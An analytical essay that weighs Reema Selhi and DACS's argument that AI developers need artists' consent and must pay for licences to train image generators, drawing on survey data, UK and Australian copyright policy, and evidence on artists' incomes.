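# Reema Selhi's case for licensing, consent and payment for artists' works in AI training

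## Reema Selhi, DACS and the argument in outline

Reema Selhi is Head of Policy and International at the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), a British non-profit organisation that manages copyright for visual artists. She argues that companies that want to train AI models on artists' works should first ask the artists' permission, and should take out a licence and pay for it. She is mainly concerned with image generators such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E, which produce pictures from written descriptions.

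Selhi's author biography lists her as a lawyer and as vice chair of the Alliance for Intellectual Property. She has made her case most fully in a short journal article, *AI and Artists* (2024), and in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 2 December 2025 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). In the article she writes for her employer, DACS, as much as for herself, and uses "we" to mean DACS. The other two witnesses on her Lords panel were Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying from books, journals and magazines, and Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights in generative AI. The peers raised some of the AI developers' objections, but no developer was on the panel to dispute what Selhi said about companies.

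### DACS and its stake

Artists founded DACS in 1984. Selhi told the committee that DACS represents 150,000 visual artists worldwide, including photographers, illustrators and fine artists. Press reports sometimes give 180,000. In an application to register as a licensing body in Ireland, DACS (2026) used that figure for the whole network of rights organisations it belongs to, which spans 36 countries.

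DACS is a collecting society, an organisation that licenses works for many rights holders, collects the fees and distributes them. The term in UK law and regulation is "collective management organisation". DACS charges artists no membership fee and covers its costs by keeping a percentage of what it collects. Its turnover in 2025 was £20.3 million, nearly all of it from three services.

| Service | What the money is for | Turnover in 2025 | Share DACS usually keeps |
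|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's Resale Right | Resale of works by galleries, auction houses and dealers | £10.7m | 15% |
| Collective licensing | Photocopying, scanning and recording of works in publications and on television | £7.3m | 14% |
| Copyright licensing | Use of a particular work, for example on a book cover | £2.4m | 25% |

Income from AI developers could come through either of the last two. Selhi told the peers that DACS was open to both bespoke licences for a single artist's work and blanket agreements, in which one fee covers a whole repertoire. Clarke (2024), in *Visual artists need better protection from AI, group warns*, reported that DACS's chief executive, Christian Zimmermann, had already asked for blanket licences run by "trusted brokers such as DACS". At its present rates, DACS would keep £25 of every £100 from a direct licence and £14 of every £100 from a collective one.

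So DACS has an interest in the outcome, though a limited one. It has no profit motive, its voting members approve how it distributes money, and its surplus before tax in 2025 was about £129,000. Its copyright licensing service lost money after overheads. But a new market in AI licences would bring DACS income and work, and a wide exception to copyright would prevent much of that market from forming. This interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence DACS gathers itself, above all its survey of artists, though it doesn't make Selhi wrong.

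### What training does with a picture

Developers train image generators on large collections of captioned pictures. Newton-Rex, who used to work at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told the peers where that model's collection came from. A separate organisation, LAION, started with Common Crawl, a scrape of the web that goes back to 2007. It picked out the image tags, the bits of code that point to a picture's address, then went to each address and took the picture, producing a dataset of 5 billion images. Newton-Rex said developers may filter such a collection for quality or size, but he called the scraping itself indiscriminate, and he described no step at which anyone asked the owners for permission.

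In rough outline, training software then adds random visual noise to a picture, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy version and the caption. The software compares the estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the user's description remains. As Newton-Rex told the committee, the finished model is a collection of numbers, not a folder of images. But a developer must copy a picture before training on it, and that copying raises the copyright issue.

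Copyright lets the owner of a work, who is usually its maker at first, control who may copy it. In Britain it covers drawings, photographs, sculptures and collages whatever their artistic quality. A copyright licence is permission from the owner, usually for a fee, to do something that would otherwise infringe copyright. An exception lets people copy for a stated purpose without permission. The UK has an exception for text and data mining, meaning the copying of works for automated analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Ministers consulted on whether to widen it, among other matters, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, and then published the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

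### The survey of 2023

Much of Selhi's evidence about artists' wishes comes from one survey. In September 2023, DACS put out an open call to artists, estates and artists' representatives, asking how AI was affecting their work and whether they had concerns about copyright. It told them that the results would help artists' voices to be heard in debates about regulation. DACS shared the link to the SurveyMonkey questionnaire through its mailing list and social media, according to DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists want the UK government to bring in safeguards* (2024). One thousand people responded, and 352 of them added comments. Artists made up 94.2% of respondents, and the rest were representatives or beneficiaries. Selhi writes that 85% of the artists had been practising for more than ten years.

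The headline results are in a press release, DACS's *New survey shows 89% of UK artists want the Government to better...*:

- 95% felt that developers should ask them before training on their work
- 94% wanted payment for such use
- 93% wanted credit
- 89% wanted the government to bring in safeguards and regulation
- 84% would sign up for a licensing scheme that paid them
- 74% were worried about the use of their work in training

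Not all respondents were hostile to the technology. DACS's *AI & Artists* records that about a third already used AI in their practice or for related tasks.

People chose whether to answer the survey, and those with strong feelings about AI and copyright had the most reason to do so. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the link, though 1,000 people is less than 1% of the number of artists DACS says it represents. The press release's title therefore goes too far in referring to "89% of UK artists". It also leaves out that the respondents included representatives and that, as Clarke reported, the poll went to members worldwide.

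The survey does show that several hundred experienced artists with some tie to DACS hold these views. Only a very lopsided sample could turn a minority opinion into 95%, so most artists connected to DACS probably want developers to ask permission, though the exact percentages deserve little weight.

If the same people answered every question, comparing their answers shows that at least 21% wanted developers to ask their permission even though they were not worried about training. They seem to want this on principle rather than out of fear. On the same assumption, at least 10% wanted payment but would not sign up for the licensing scheme. DJS Research also reports that 69% were concerned about AI imitating their style. A training licence might not help them much, because copyright generally protects a particular picture rather than a style.

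The 84% figure needs the most care, since Selhi uses it as evidence that artists are willing to license. The press release says these respondents "would sign up" for a mechanism, her article says they favour a scheme that pays a royalty, and she told the Lords that they would agree to license their works if paid. These commitments are not quite the same, and respondents answered without a price in view. An artist who imagines £100 a work may well say yes, but refuse a few pence. The figure shows that respondents are open to paid licensing, but not how many works they would offer at a fee that a developer would accept.

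DACS made five recommendations based on the survey. It said developers should obtain artists' authorisation and comply with copyright law, and should disclose what they trained on. It also said government should regulate the use of personal data, misinformation and deepfakes, adopt blanket licences and levies, as other countries have, and improve artists' pay and their training in AI. DACS already held most of these positions, and the survey added figures to support them. Most of the artists it brought together in December 2021 considered licensing vital. In a response under Selhi's name to the government's AI white paper of March 2023, DACS called for prior consent and for licences instead of wide exceptions.

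Two of the recommendations, levies and consent, are also in tension. A levy is a charge set by law on a product or service and shared among rights holders, without anyone seeking permission for each use. It can pay artists, but it does not let them refuse. In her article, Selhi praises levies and also insists on consent, but she does not say which should take priority.

### The argument in steps

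Selhi does not number her premises. Put together from the article and the Lords evidence, they run:

1. Developers train their models on artists' works.
2. Copyright makes that use subject to the artist's permission.
3. Use without permission or payment harms artists, or takes value from them.
4. Licensing is practicable.
5. Therefore developers should take out licences and pay.

The first premise is secure as a general statement about image generators, but an individual artist will find it much harder to establish about a particular model. In *Artists should receive retrospective payments for works used to train AI*, Derek Brazell of the Association of Illustrators told Ware (2025) that his own illustrations had turned up on websites such as Have I Been Trained?, where artists can search AI datasets. But artists can search only the datasets that someone has made searchable. Selhi therefore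 demands training-data transparency, meaning that developers disclose which works they used and where they got them.

Selhi treats the second premise as settled. She told the peers that, under copyright law, using someone's work without permission clearly infringes their rights. This is a lawyer's reading of the present law from one side of the dispute. Ministers had by then repeatedly told the Commons that the law was uncertain, as Newton-Rex complained in the same session. Her reading may also not apply when a developer copies works in a country with different rules.

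The third premise contains two separate claims, one about harm and one about value. Selhi writes that clients in graphics, photography and illustration already choose AI images over human work, and a newer survey by the Association of Illustrators, covered in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026), points the same way. She also argues that generated pictures derive from what artists made and that the artists get nothing for it. A sculptor who has never lost a commission to AI could still make this second complaint, so doubts about AI's effect on the job market weaken it less. But it needs some account of why profiting from another person's work creates an obligation to pay, since people learn from one another's pictures all the time and owe nothing. Selhi's answer is copyright, so the claim about value depends on the argument's second premise.

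She bases the fourth on DACS's four decades of licensing and its members' willingness. She also told the committee that DACS had approached almost all the companies that make image generators, and that many replied that they would wait for the outcome of the government's consultation. DACS also had a bank of some 200,000 high-quality images to offer, some of them available nowhere else, but no AI company wanted to pay for them. Selhi's explanation is that the companies thought they could probably get such content for free. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if developers judged the images to be worth less than DACS would charge. Her evidence shows that DACS is willing to sell licences but does not yet show that AI companies would buy them.

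If the first two premises are true, developers who copy works in Britain for commercial training already need licences, and the third premise adds only moral weight. But Parliament could make the second premise false by passing a wide enough exception. The case would then rest on the third and fourth premises, as reasons why Parliament should not have passed it. Selhi says that the law already requires permission, and she also told the peers that the best thing the government could do was to rule out a new text and data mining exception.

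In the article, Selhi also says that opt-out tools are no substitute for licensing works that developers have already used. DACS went further in October 2025, joining the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers and the picture-licensing society PICSEL in calling for retrospective settlements, as Ware reported.

Selhi does not want image generators banned. "It is wrong to suggest that artists cannot live with AI", she writes, but it has to be fair. By fair she means that artists can find out which works a developer used, can consent to the use or effectively prevent it, and are properly paid. She described to the Lords projects that many artists would welcome, such as a gallery installation in which visitors play with AI images based on one artist's work. Other artists will not want to take part, and a permission system has to let them refuse. DACS's existing licensing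 already does this, and in 2025 it had to decline 24 requests because the rights holder said no.

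## Why she wants permission first and rejects an opt-out

Selhi uses "consent" to mean that the artist has authorised a use before the developer makes it. This is usually called an opt-in, and it lets a developer use a work only if the owner has agreed. An opt-out lets a developer use a work unless the owner has objected. An artist who clearly says yes or no should get the same result under either system. The systems differ when an artist says nothing, perhaps because she has never heard of the developer, or because she is dead and her heirs don't follow AI news. Her pictures then stay out of training under an opt-in but go in under an opt-out.

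An opt-out would let developers use any work whose owner hasn't objected without a licence, so an artist who says nothing loses the fee as well as the choice. An opt-in shifts the work to developers, because one who wants billions of pictures must first find out who owns them. In DACS's survey, 95% of respondents wanted developers to ask permission.

### The opt-out the government preferred

The consultation that ministers opened in December 2024 offered four options, which the UK Government numbered from 0 to 3.

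| Option | What it would do | Could a company train commercially in the UK without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | Not under the existing exception, which covers only non-commercial research |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | No |
| 2 | Create a broad data mining exception | Yes, and owners could not object |
| 3 | Create a data mining exception with an opt-out and transparency measures | Yes, unless the owner had opted out |

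Ministers said at the outset that they preferred option 3, which they hoped would make Britain a competitive place to train models while leaving owners a way to object. Selhi's request to the Lords looks most like option 0 with transparency rules added. She thought ministers could require disclosure without revising copyright law.

### Her objections, and Newton-Rex's

Selhi's main complaint is about the work an opt-out would create for artists. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that the government's preference for an opt-out had shown artists how little it understood them, since a creator might make 1,000 or 2,000 images a day and would have to opt them all out. If a photographer made 1,000 images on each of 200 working days, and opting out took ten seconds an image, she would need more than 550 hours to opt out a year's output, or about fourteen full working weeks.

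A website's owner can add a few lines to a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from the whole site. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, argues in *AI and Copyright Opt out* (2025) that such tools already make opting out technically practicable. It points to extensions from Google and Apple that let a site refuse AI training but still appear in search results, and to the internet services company Cloudflare, which lets even non-paying customers block AI bots. This would answer most of Selhi's complaint for a photographer who shows her work only on her own site.

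Few photographers are in that position. Newton-Rex's essay *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024) describes a photograph that ends up in an advertisement on someone else's website, where the photographer's robots.txt file has no effect. Obeying such files is also voluntary, and Newton-Rex writes that some companies have ignored them while claiming to comply. He gave the peers an example from his own work as a choral composer. Choirs buy his sheet music, perform it and sometimes broadcast the recording without telling him, so he has no chance to opt it out.

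This is a better argument than the one about daily output, and it is especially strong for pictures. Selhi told the peers that an image may appear on a book's cover, inside the book, or in someone else's photograph of a gallery wall. A setting for a whole website is quick to use but misses these copies. A central register might catch more of them if developers had to compare their training images with the registered ones. Alina Trapova, a copyright lecturer at University College London, told the Communications and Digital Committee that a study was under way on whether the EU's intellectual property office could become a hub for opt-outs. Better tools can reduce the work of opting out, but artists would still have to do it, since they would need to know about the register and send in their works.

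Newton-Rex also argues that few people use an opt-out. He once ran such a scheme at an AI company, and fewer than 10% of those eligible opted out. He thinks the rest missed the email or didn't understand what it meant, but some may not have minded. His figure can't separate those groups, and he gave the peers no details of who received the offer. Still, a developer can't assume that everyone who didn't opt out agreed, especially when nearly everyone who answered DACS's survey wanted to be asked.

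An early opt-out scheme for image generators was similar. Stability AI said it would honour objections that artists registered through the website Have I Been Trained?, and the newsletter AI as Normal Technology reported that people had opted out more than 80 million artworks within a few months. That was only about 1.6% of the 5 billion images in the LAION dataset, and no law required the company to honour the objections.

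Either default gets some artists' wishes wrong. An opt-in leaves out artists who would gladly have taken the money but never saw the offer. Selhi's position makes sense if wrongly using a work is worse than wrongly leaving it out, and for the artist it usually is, because she can still license a picture later, but removing it from a trained model is much harder.

Selhi wrote in 2024 that opt-out tools do not replace a licence for works already used. An objection that reaches a developer after training can keep a picture out of the next model, but it does not undo the copy already made or the picture's effect on the existing model's weights. An opt-in introduced today would not fix this either, so past use needs a separate remedy. Selhi proposes a licence and payment.

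The European Union adopted an opt-out in its 2019 copyright directive, which allows commercial text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law at Stockholm University, told the peers in November 2025 that national courts disagreed about how an owner must do this. Courts in Hungary and the Netherlands had favoured a machine-readable signal such as robots.txt, while courts in Germany and Denmark had accepted ordinary language. So a photographer who wrote "no AI training" at the foot of her website might have opted out in Hamburg but not in Amsterdam. Legislators could fix that with a common standard, but would find it harder to deal with copies of her photographs on other people's sites.

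Newton-Rex added a legal objection. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not allow exceptions that unreasonably prejudice an author's legitimate interests. He told the committee that the barrister Nicholas Caddick KC had concluded that option 3 might well breach the convention. Newton-Rex agrees, because a model trained on someone's work may compete with that person. Unlike Selhi's complaint about burden, this objection depends on evidence of whether, and how much, such competition causes economic harm.

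### Is the law already clear?

Selhi's premise that copyright already requires permission is a natural reading of the statute, since the British data mining exception covers only non-commercial research. Rosati gave the peers much the same general rule, that an act restricted by copyright needs a licence unless an exception covers it. She saw no need to update British law on text and data mining.

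Other specialists are less comfortable. Rosati herself pointed out that the British exception had not been tested in court, and that whether a use is commercial depends on the facts. Trapova said copyright law needed updating in light of AI, and she prefers guidance from legislators to years of expensive litigation. A University of Cambridge report that is sympathetic to the creative industries also describes the copyright questions as unresolved, and says this makes the future less certain for visual artists, among others.

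Even if Selhi reads the statute correctly, her reading may not help artists much, as *Getty Images v Stability AI* shows. Getty, a large picture agency, sued Stability AI in the UK. According to Newton-Rex, Getty dropped its claim of primary infringement, which concerned copying pictures for training, because it could not prove that the training had happened in Britain. The court therefore did not rule on whether training in Britain would have infringed copyright. Newton-Rex, a campaigner, believes Stability would almost certainly have lost on that point, which may be right but is only his prediction.

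British copyright restricts copying in Britain. If a company copies a Leeds illustrator's drawings onto servers in Virginia, she has to rely on American law. Developers argue that training is fair use under that law, a flexible defence that courts apply case by case. Newton-Rex described one American judgment in Meta's favour in which the judge blamed the claimants' weak arguments and expected many such cases to end differently. The UK Government lists the United States, the EU and Japan as places where, under certain conditions, training on publicly available works without negotiating a licence is lawful or arguably lawful.

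So Selhi's premise needs a limit she did not state to the peers. A company very probably needs permission to copy artists' works in Britain for commercial training, but the clarity of British law does not matter if the company trains elsewhere.

### Would training simply move abroad?

Technology companies say that if Britain requires permission, developers will train their models in countries that don't. In its March 2026 report, the government partly agrees. It expects most training to take place under the most permissive laws, but adds that other factors matter and that nobody knows how much investment a change in copyright law would bring to Britain.

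Australian law has no exception for AI training. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training models there while "copyright barriers" stand in the way. OpenAI has reason to exaggerate its reluctance when negotiating with a government, but it can train models elsewhere, so the threat is at least credible.

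Newton-Rex told the peers that he was happy to deter companies that had taken other people's work, and that Britain had failed to produce a Google or a Facebook for reasons unrelated to copyright. The first point will not persuade a minister who wants data centres. The second is more useful because it raises the question of what Britain would gain by weakening copyright law.

Even some respondents from the AI and research sectors objected to the opt-out. They told the government that it was more restrictive than the rules in other countries and so would not make Britain competitive. Artists would have given up the default in their favour, and the training might have gone abroad anyway. Selhi did not use this argument, which seems to me the best practical one against the opt-out.

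Relocation is a much stronger objection to another of her claims, that firmly refusing an exception would lead companies to buy licences. A company that trains in Virginia owes British artists nothing under British law, whether or not Parliament creates an exception.

### Would ruling out an exception unlock licensing?

Selhi told the peers that a clear statement from ministers would unlock "an awful lot of licensing potential". Newton-Rex's evidence makes this plausible. He said AI companies take licences mainly when they see a legal risk, which is one reason he has seen the most demand in music, where record labels are quick to sue. He also knew of investors who had turned down companies for paying for training data when their rivals did not. The promise of a copyright exception makes it less risky for AI companies to put off licensing, so a firm refusal should encourage them to take licences.

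Her direct evidence is the replies DACS received when it offered image-generation companies a licence that didn't involve delivering files. Many of them chose to wait for the consultation, as Selhi's theory predicts, but waiting is also a polite way to turn down an offer. Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, more than two years before this consultation opened, so the consultation can't explain why Stable Diffusion's makers took no licences at the start. Selhi could fairly answer that British governments had been consulting on AI and copyright since 2021. Even so, none of the companies committed in their replies to buying a licence once the consultation was over.

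DACS's unsold bank of about 200,000 images is a second test, because DACS could supply the files as well as permission to use them. The bank includes a few pictures that the Andy Warhol Foundation released from its archive specifically for DACS.

Selhi's explanation, that the companies expected to get such content free, can't be complete, because she also says the Warhol images are not available elsewhere. The bank's size may matter too. It holds one image for every 25,000 in LAION's collection, so it would hardly change the training of a large general model. Companies do sometimes pay for pictures. Selhi mentioned Getty's agreement with Perplexity, an AI search company. She calls it a content deal, rather than a copyright licence that benefits rights holders, because Perplexity bought access to high-quality images and metadata. If a company will pay Getty but not DACS, it may want a bigger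 collection or better metadata, or it may dislike the price, and ruling out an exception would not change any of these.

Newton-Rex counted at least 30 very large deals between AI companies and rights holders before 2025. The EU already had its exception by then and Britain had not ruled one out, so licensing can grow under unfriendly or unsettled law, at least for big publishers and agencies. But Trapova warned that confidentiality agreements hide the terms, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a company signed because of the European opt-out, a lawsuit in another country or ordinary commercial need.

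### The Australian comparison

Selhi's only example of a country where refusal had worked was Australia, whose government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. About five weeks later, she told the peers that this had "anecdotally" encouraged licensing there. Few companies negotiate and sign a major licence in that time, so at most she could have heard of new licensing talks.

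Later evidence points the other way. In September 2026 APRA AMCOS, which licenses music in Australia, told a parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in the country in four years, including the eleven months after the refusal. APRA AMCOS has its own interest in the argument, and its statement does not rule out deals with smaller companies. The complaint is still awkward for Selhi because it comes from a collecting society much like her own that was ready to sell licences. Information Age reported that APRA AMCOS's chief executive, Dean Ormston, invited AI companies to say what they needed and negotiate a price.

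Selhi has a partial defence because Australia never settled the question. In the same statement that ruled out the exception, the government announced talks on a new paid collective licensing framework, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025). The following summer, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still said in a speech that no company should train on Australian work "without the artist's control", as AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) reports. But his attorney-general was meanwhile consulting on three models, which the law firm Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* lists as statutory licensing, collective licensing and voluntary regimes. Under a statutory licence, the law grants permission in return for payment, so the owner cannot refuse.

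On 15 September 2026, Senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation papers in the Senate. Information Age describes two proposals. Under the first, an AI company that had struck deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material that its owner had not protected. The second resembled an extended collective licence, under which collecting societies would sign deals that also covered creators in the same field who had never joined them. Both proposals required creators to "digitally protect" their work to keep it out of training. The opposition's Michaelia Cash called the plan a data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on", which seems a fair description.

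Rights holders outside Australia protested. In an open letter to Albanese, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations objected to "flipping the default". The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members represent illustrators and photographers among others, wrote that owners can negotiate a fair price only if they can refuse a bad one. This argument links Selhi's demands for consent and payment more closely than she does.

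In its report of 24 November, the Australian Parliament's joint committee on AI recommended that the government make it easier and fairer for creators to get paid when companies train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. But Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, points out that the committee did not say how a payment mechanism would work, and that paying creators for training is different from asking them about it. Four days before the report, Shine Lawyers had begun investigating a possible class action over training without consent. Draft legislation is due in early 2027.

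Australia's refusal is a problem for Selhi's argument because it lasted less than a year before ministers began to consider ways around it. An AI company that decided in October 2025 to wait and see would have felt by the following September that it had made the right choice. A refusal that everyone believed to be permanent might lead companies to negotiate, but Australia has not provided one.

### Where Britain stands

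Selhi has won the argument about the opt-out in Britain, at least for now. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected option 3, the exception with an opt-out. Many of those responses came from the creative industries and used or built on template letters, so the result is a better measure of the strength of organised opposition than of public opinion. On 18 March 2026 the UK Government reported that it no longer preferred this option.

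The government did not make the promise she had asked for. It said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that a change would serve both the creative industries and the wider economy. It would gather more evidence, consider other approaches and leave the licensing market alone for now. The law stayed the same, but a future exception remained possible, so an image company that had told DACS it was waiting for the government could keep waiting.

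MPs were still asking for a plan that autumn. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries (*AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked which department was now in charge of AI and copyright, what the government was doing for the emerging collective licensing market, including for smaller creators, and when it would publish its review of the ways creators can control their work online. She asked him to reply by 30 October.

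## Fair payment and the claim of economic harm

Selhi and DACS want payment as well as permission, and they usually make three claims together to support it: that developers owe artists a fee for using their works, that AI images take commissions artists would otherwise have had, and that artists earn too little to absorb the loss. All three appear within two paragraphs of Selhi's article.

Whether artists are owed a fee and whether AI harms them economically are separate questions, as the Andy Warhol Foundation shows. Warhol died in 1987 and can't lose a commission, and few people would call his foundation badly paid. But if a developer copied his pictures where the law required a licence, it still owes the foundation a fee. An illustrator who graduated last summer, by contrast, could lose half her work to image generators and have no copyright claim against their developers, because she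 had published nothing for them to copy when they gathered their pictures.

So the case for a fee doesn't depend on proof that artists have lost work or earn little. A fee also wouldn't bring lost work back. A developer that had licensed every picture in its collection could still sell cheap images to the art directors who commission artists, and the artists who lost the most might not be the ones it had paid.

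### What £12,500 measures

Selhi's 2024 article puts artists' median pay at £12,500 a year, and her footnote leads to a survey that the consultancy TBR ran in spring 2016. TBR's summary report, *Livelihoods of Visual Artists* (2018), gives means instead. The 2,007 artists who responded had a mean total income of £16,150 in 2015, of which £6,020 came from their art. Two-thirds earned less than £5,000 from art, so a median of £12,500 must include income from their other jobs.

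An income figure for 2015 shows that many artists had little money to fall back on when image generators arrived. It isn't evidence of any harm the generators did, because it predates Stable Diffusion by seven years.

A later survey supports the number, though it measured something different. DACS commissioned and funded CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, to survey 1,451 visual artists. According to CREATe's *New Report* (2024), those whose main occupation was visual art had a median self-employed income of £12,500 in 2023, about half of what a full-time worker on the minimum wage earned. Selhi therefore had recent evidence when she told the peers in December 2025 that artists earned around £12,500 on average.

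The *Artists Livelihoods Report* (2026) gives the same figure, £12,500, as the median artistic income for 2024, including teaching. Three surveys that define income differently have therefore found the same median. That may be coincidence, but £12,500 is also the midpoint of a band from £10,000 to £15,000, and CREATe's medians for women (£7,500) and disabled artists (£3,750) look like midpoints too. If the researchers recorded incomes in bands, they could easily miss a change of about a thousand pounds.

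CREATe also found that median self-employed income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. Image generators were widely available for little more than the last of those thirteen years, and comparing two years doesn't show when income fell, so the figure can't show whether AI contributed. The lead researchers, Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, pointed to Covid-19 and Brexit. More than half of their respondents said demand for their services had changed after Brexit, and nearly all of those said the change was for the worse.

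### Who says they have lost work

Selhi's own evidence on lost commissions is limited. In comments on DACS's 2023 survey, some artists described losing jobs or opportunities because clients preferred AI images. She does not say how many, so the comments show that this happens but not how often.

Trade bodies have since surveyed their members. The Society of Authors figures below come from The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. The figures for photographers come from 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, evidence to the Lords, and PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The Association of Illustrators figures come from the Beijing News's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026).

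| Who asked | When | Who answered | Share who reported losing work to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors | 2024 | 787 members, some of them illustrators | A quarter of illustrators |
| Association of Photographers | September 2024 | Members | 30% |
| Association of Photographers | Early 2025 | Members | 58% |
| Association of Photographers | January 2026 | About 600 of 3,000 members | 58% |
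| Association of Illustrators | 2026 | 549 illustrators | 46% |

Only a fifth of the photographers' association's members replied to the 2026 survey, and those who had lost work had more reason to reply. If the answers are accurate, at least about 12% of all members, some 350 people, had lost work. That minimum assumes that none of the members who didn't reply had lost any.

The sums of money are less reliable. Isabelle Doran, chief executive of the Association of Photographers, told the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2025 that members had lost an average of about £14,400 each, or £43 million in all. The total is the average multiplied by the association's 3,000 members, who include students, agents and affiliated businesses. By January 2026 the average reported loss had reached about £35,000. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within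 five years* correctly describes this as a 142% rise in losses. The association's own press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), describes it as a 142% fall in income, which is impossible. PetaPixel reported that respondents' income had risen by 10% in a year.

Rising income doesn't disprove the losses, since a photographer can lose one job to AI and win two others. Photographers also pass on much of the money they are paid. Doran quoted a member whose takings had dropped by £100,000, of which only about £20,000 was for photography and the rest was for studio equipment, styling and production. But the 58% is a poor guide to how much poorer AI has made photographers, if at all.

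The illustrators' results are more worrying. The share who had lost work because a client chose generative AI rose from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the past twelve months, including 22% who said it had fallen by more than half. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the cost, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. For someone on £12,500, a loss of £2,500 is a fifth of their income. Low pay makes losing a commission more serious, though it does not prove that AI was the cause.

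AI is also changing the jobs that remain. Of the illustrators, 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw AI images, 31% had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% had been given shorter deadlines. Corrêa de Brito (2026) notes in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comics artists had lost work to AI and taken jobs redrawing its output.

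In the invitation to its survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators mentioned reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of creative work, and said it wanted decision-makers to understand what was happening. That is candid, but it would attract illustrators with a grievance. To its credit, the association also warned in its findings against blaming AI for everything, because the economy was weak and creative budgets had been shrinking for years.

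Illustrators may also be wrong about why they lost a job. Clients who stop calling rarely explain why, so illustrators may blame AI for work they lost to a budget cut, or never learn that a commission went to an image generator.

### What marketplace data add

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking at what artists do instead of asking them. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses data from Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators post their pictures. After AI image generation arrived, illustrators who drew characters from series with many AI images cut their uploads by more than those whose series had less AI competition. Illustrators with more exposure to AI also avoided the tags that AI images tended to have, and began drawing from more series.

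A weak economy would probably affect people who draw Pokémon about as much as people who draw something else, so it can't easily explain the difference between them, whereas it might explain the results of the British surveys. The data also cover illustrators who would never fill in a questionnaire. But the data measure uploads rather than sales. Someone who posts less may be earning as much as before, or may be hiding her work from scrapers. British photographers seem to be hiding theirs. The number of pictures on the websites of the photographers' association's members fell by 46% in a year, and the association thinks scraping is the most likely reason.

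Adobe, which sells AI image tools, is more optimistic in *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026). The company compared American job advertisements six months apart, found more openings for creative professionals and concluded that AI was redistributing work, not replacing it. But six months is a short time, and job advertisements mostly miss freelance commissions. Selhi writes that more than 70% of artists are freelancers, so staff jobs could easily increase while the kind of work most artists do declines.

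In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, the economist Christos Makridis studies the technology's effect on artists in the labour market. He argues that creative work is already being reorganised, and that artists may face longer hours before their pay adjusts. Illustrators who now redraw AI images fit this pattern.

None of these researchers tracked what British freelance artists earned before and after 2022. The Pixiv study is evidence that AI competition is hurting some illustrators, but it doesn't estimate what British artists have lost.

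### The government's missing figures

The UK Government also put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of the four options in its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and did not choose between them, because the evidence was changing too quickly. It considers it unclear whether AI will mainly assist or displace creative workers, but expects freelancers and small businesses to suffer most if revenue moves from human creators to AI firms.

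The assessment supports Selhi's case in some ways and weakens it in others. Requiring licences in all cases might increase artists' pay, but if the licences cost too much relative to the value of the British market, some overseas developers might delay or withdraw their products. That would hurt creative businesses too, since 43% of them already use AI, compared with 25% of all businesses. On the other hand, the government puts the global market for training data at £2.2 billion, only about 1% of investment in AI in 2024. Developers could probably afford to pay more for data, although the market is so small partly because they have taken so much data without paying.

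Selhi writes that the creative sector brings in £126 billion a year, and that the government should not help AI companies at its expense. But the official definition of the creative industries includes software and computer services, which made up £62 billion of the £146 billion total in 2024, and many AI developers belong to that group. The industry total is also a bad guide to how artists are doing, because the creative industries grew by 60% between 2010 and 2024, a period in which CREATe found that the typical artist's self-employed income had nearly halved.

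### Is competition a wrong?

Even if the losses are as large as the photographers believe, it would not follow that copyright should compensate for them. In the nineteenth century, photography took much of the trade of painters of portrait miniatures, and nobody thinks that photographers owed them a fee. Copyright lets an owner object to copying, but not to competition from a cheaper rival. If one company trains an image generator on scraped pictures and another uses only pictures it has licensed, either could take a book cover commission from the same illustrator. She would have a copyright complaint only against the company that copied her work without permission.

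Selhi could reply that photographers did not need to copy miniatures to build their trade, whereas AI developers copied artists' pictures to build theirs. I think this is a good reply, but it is again an argument for a fee, and it would be just as good if no artist had lost a commission.

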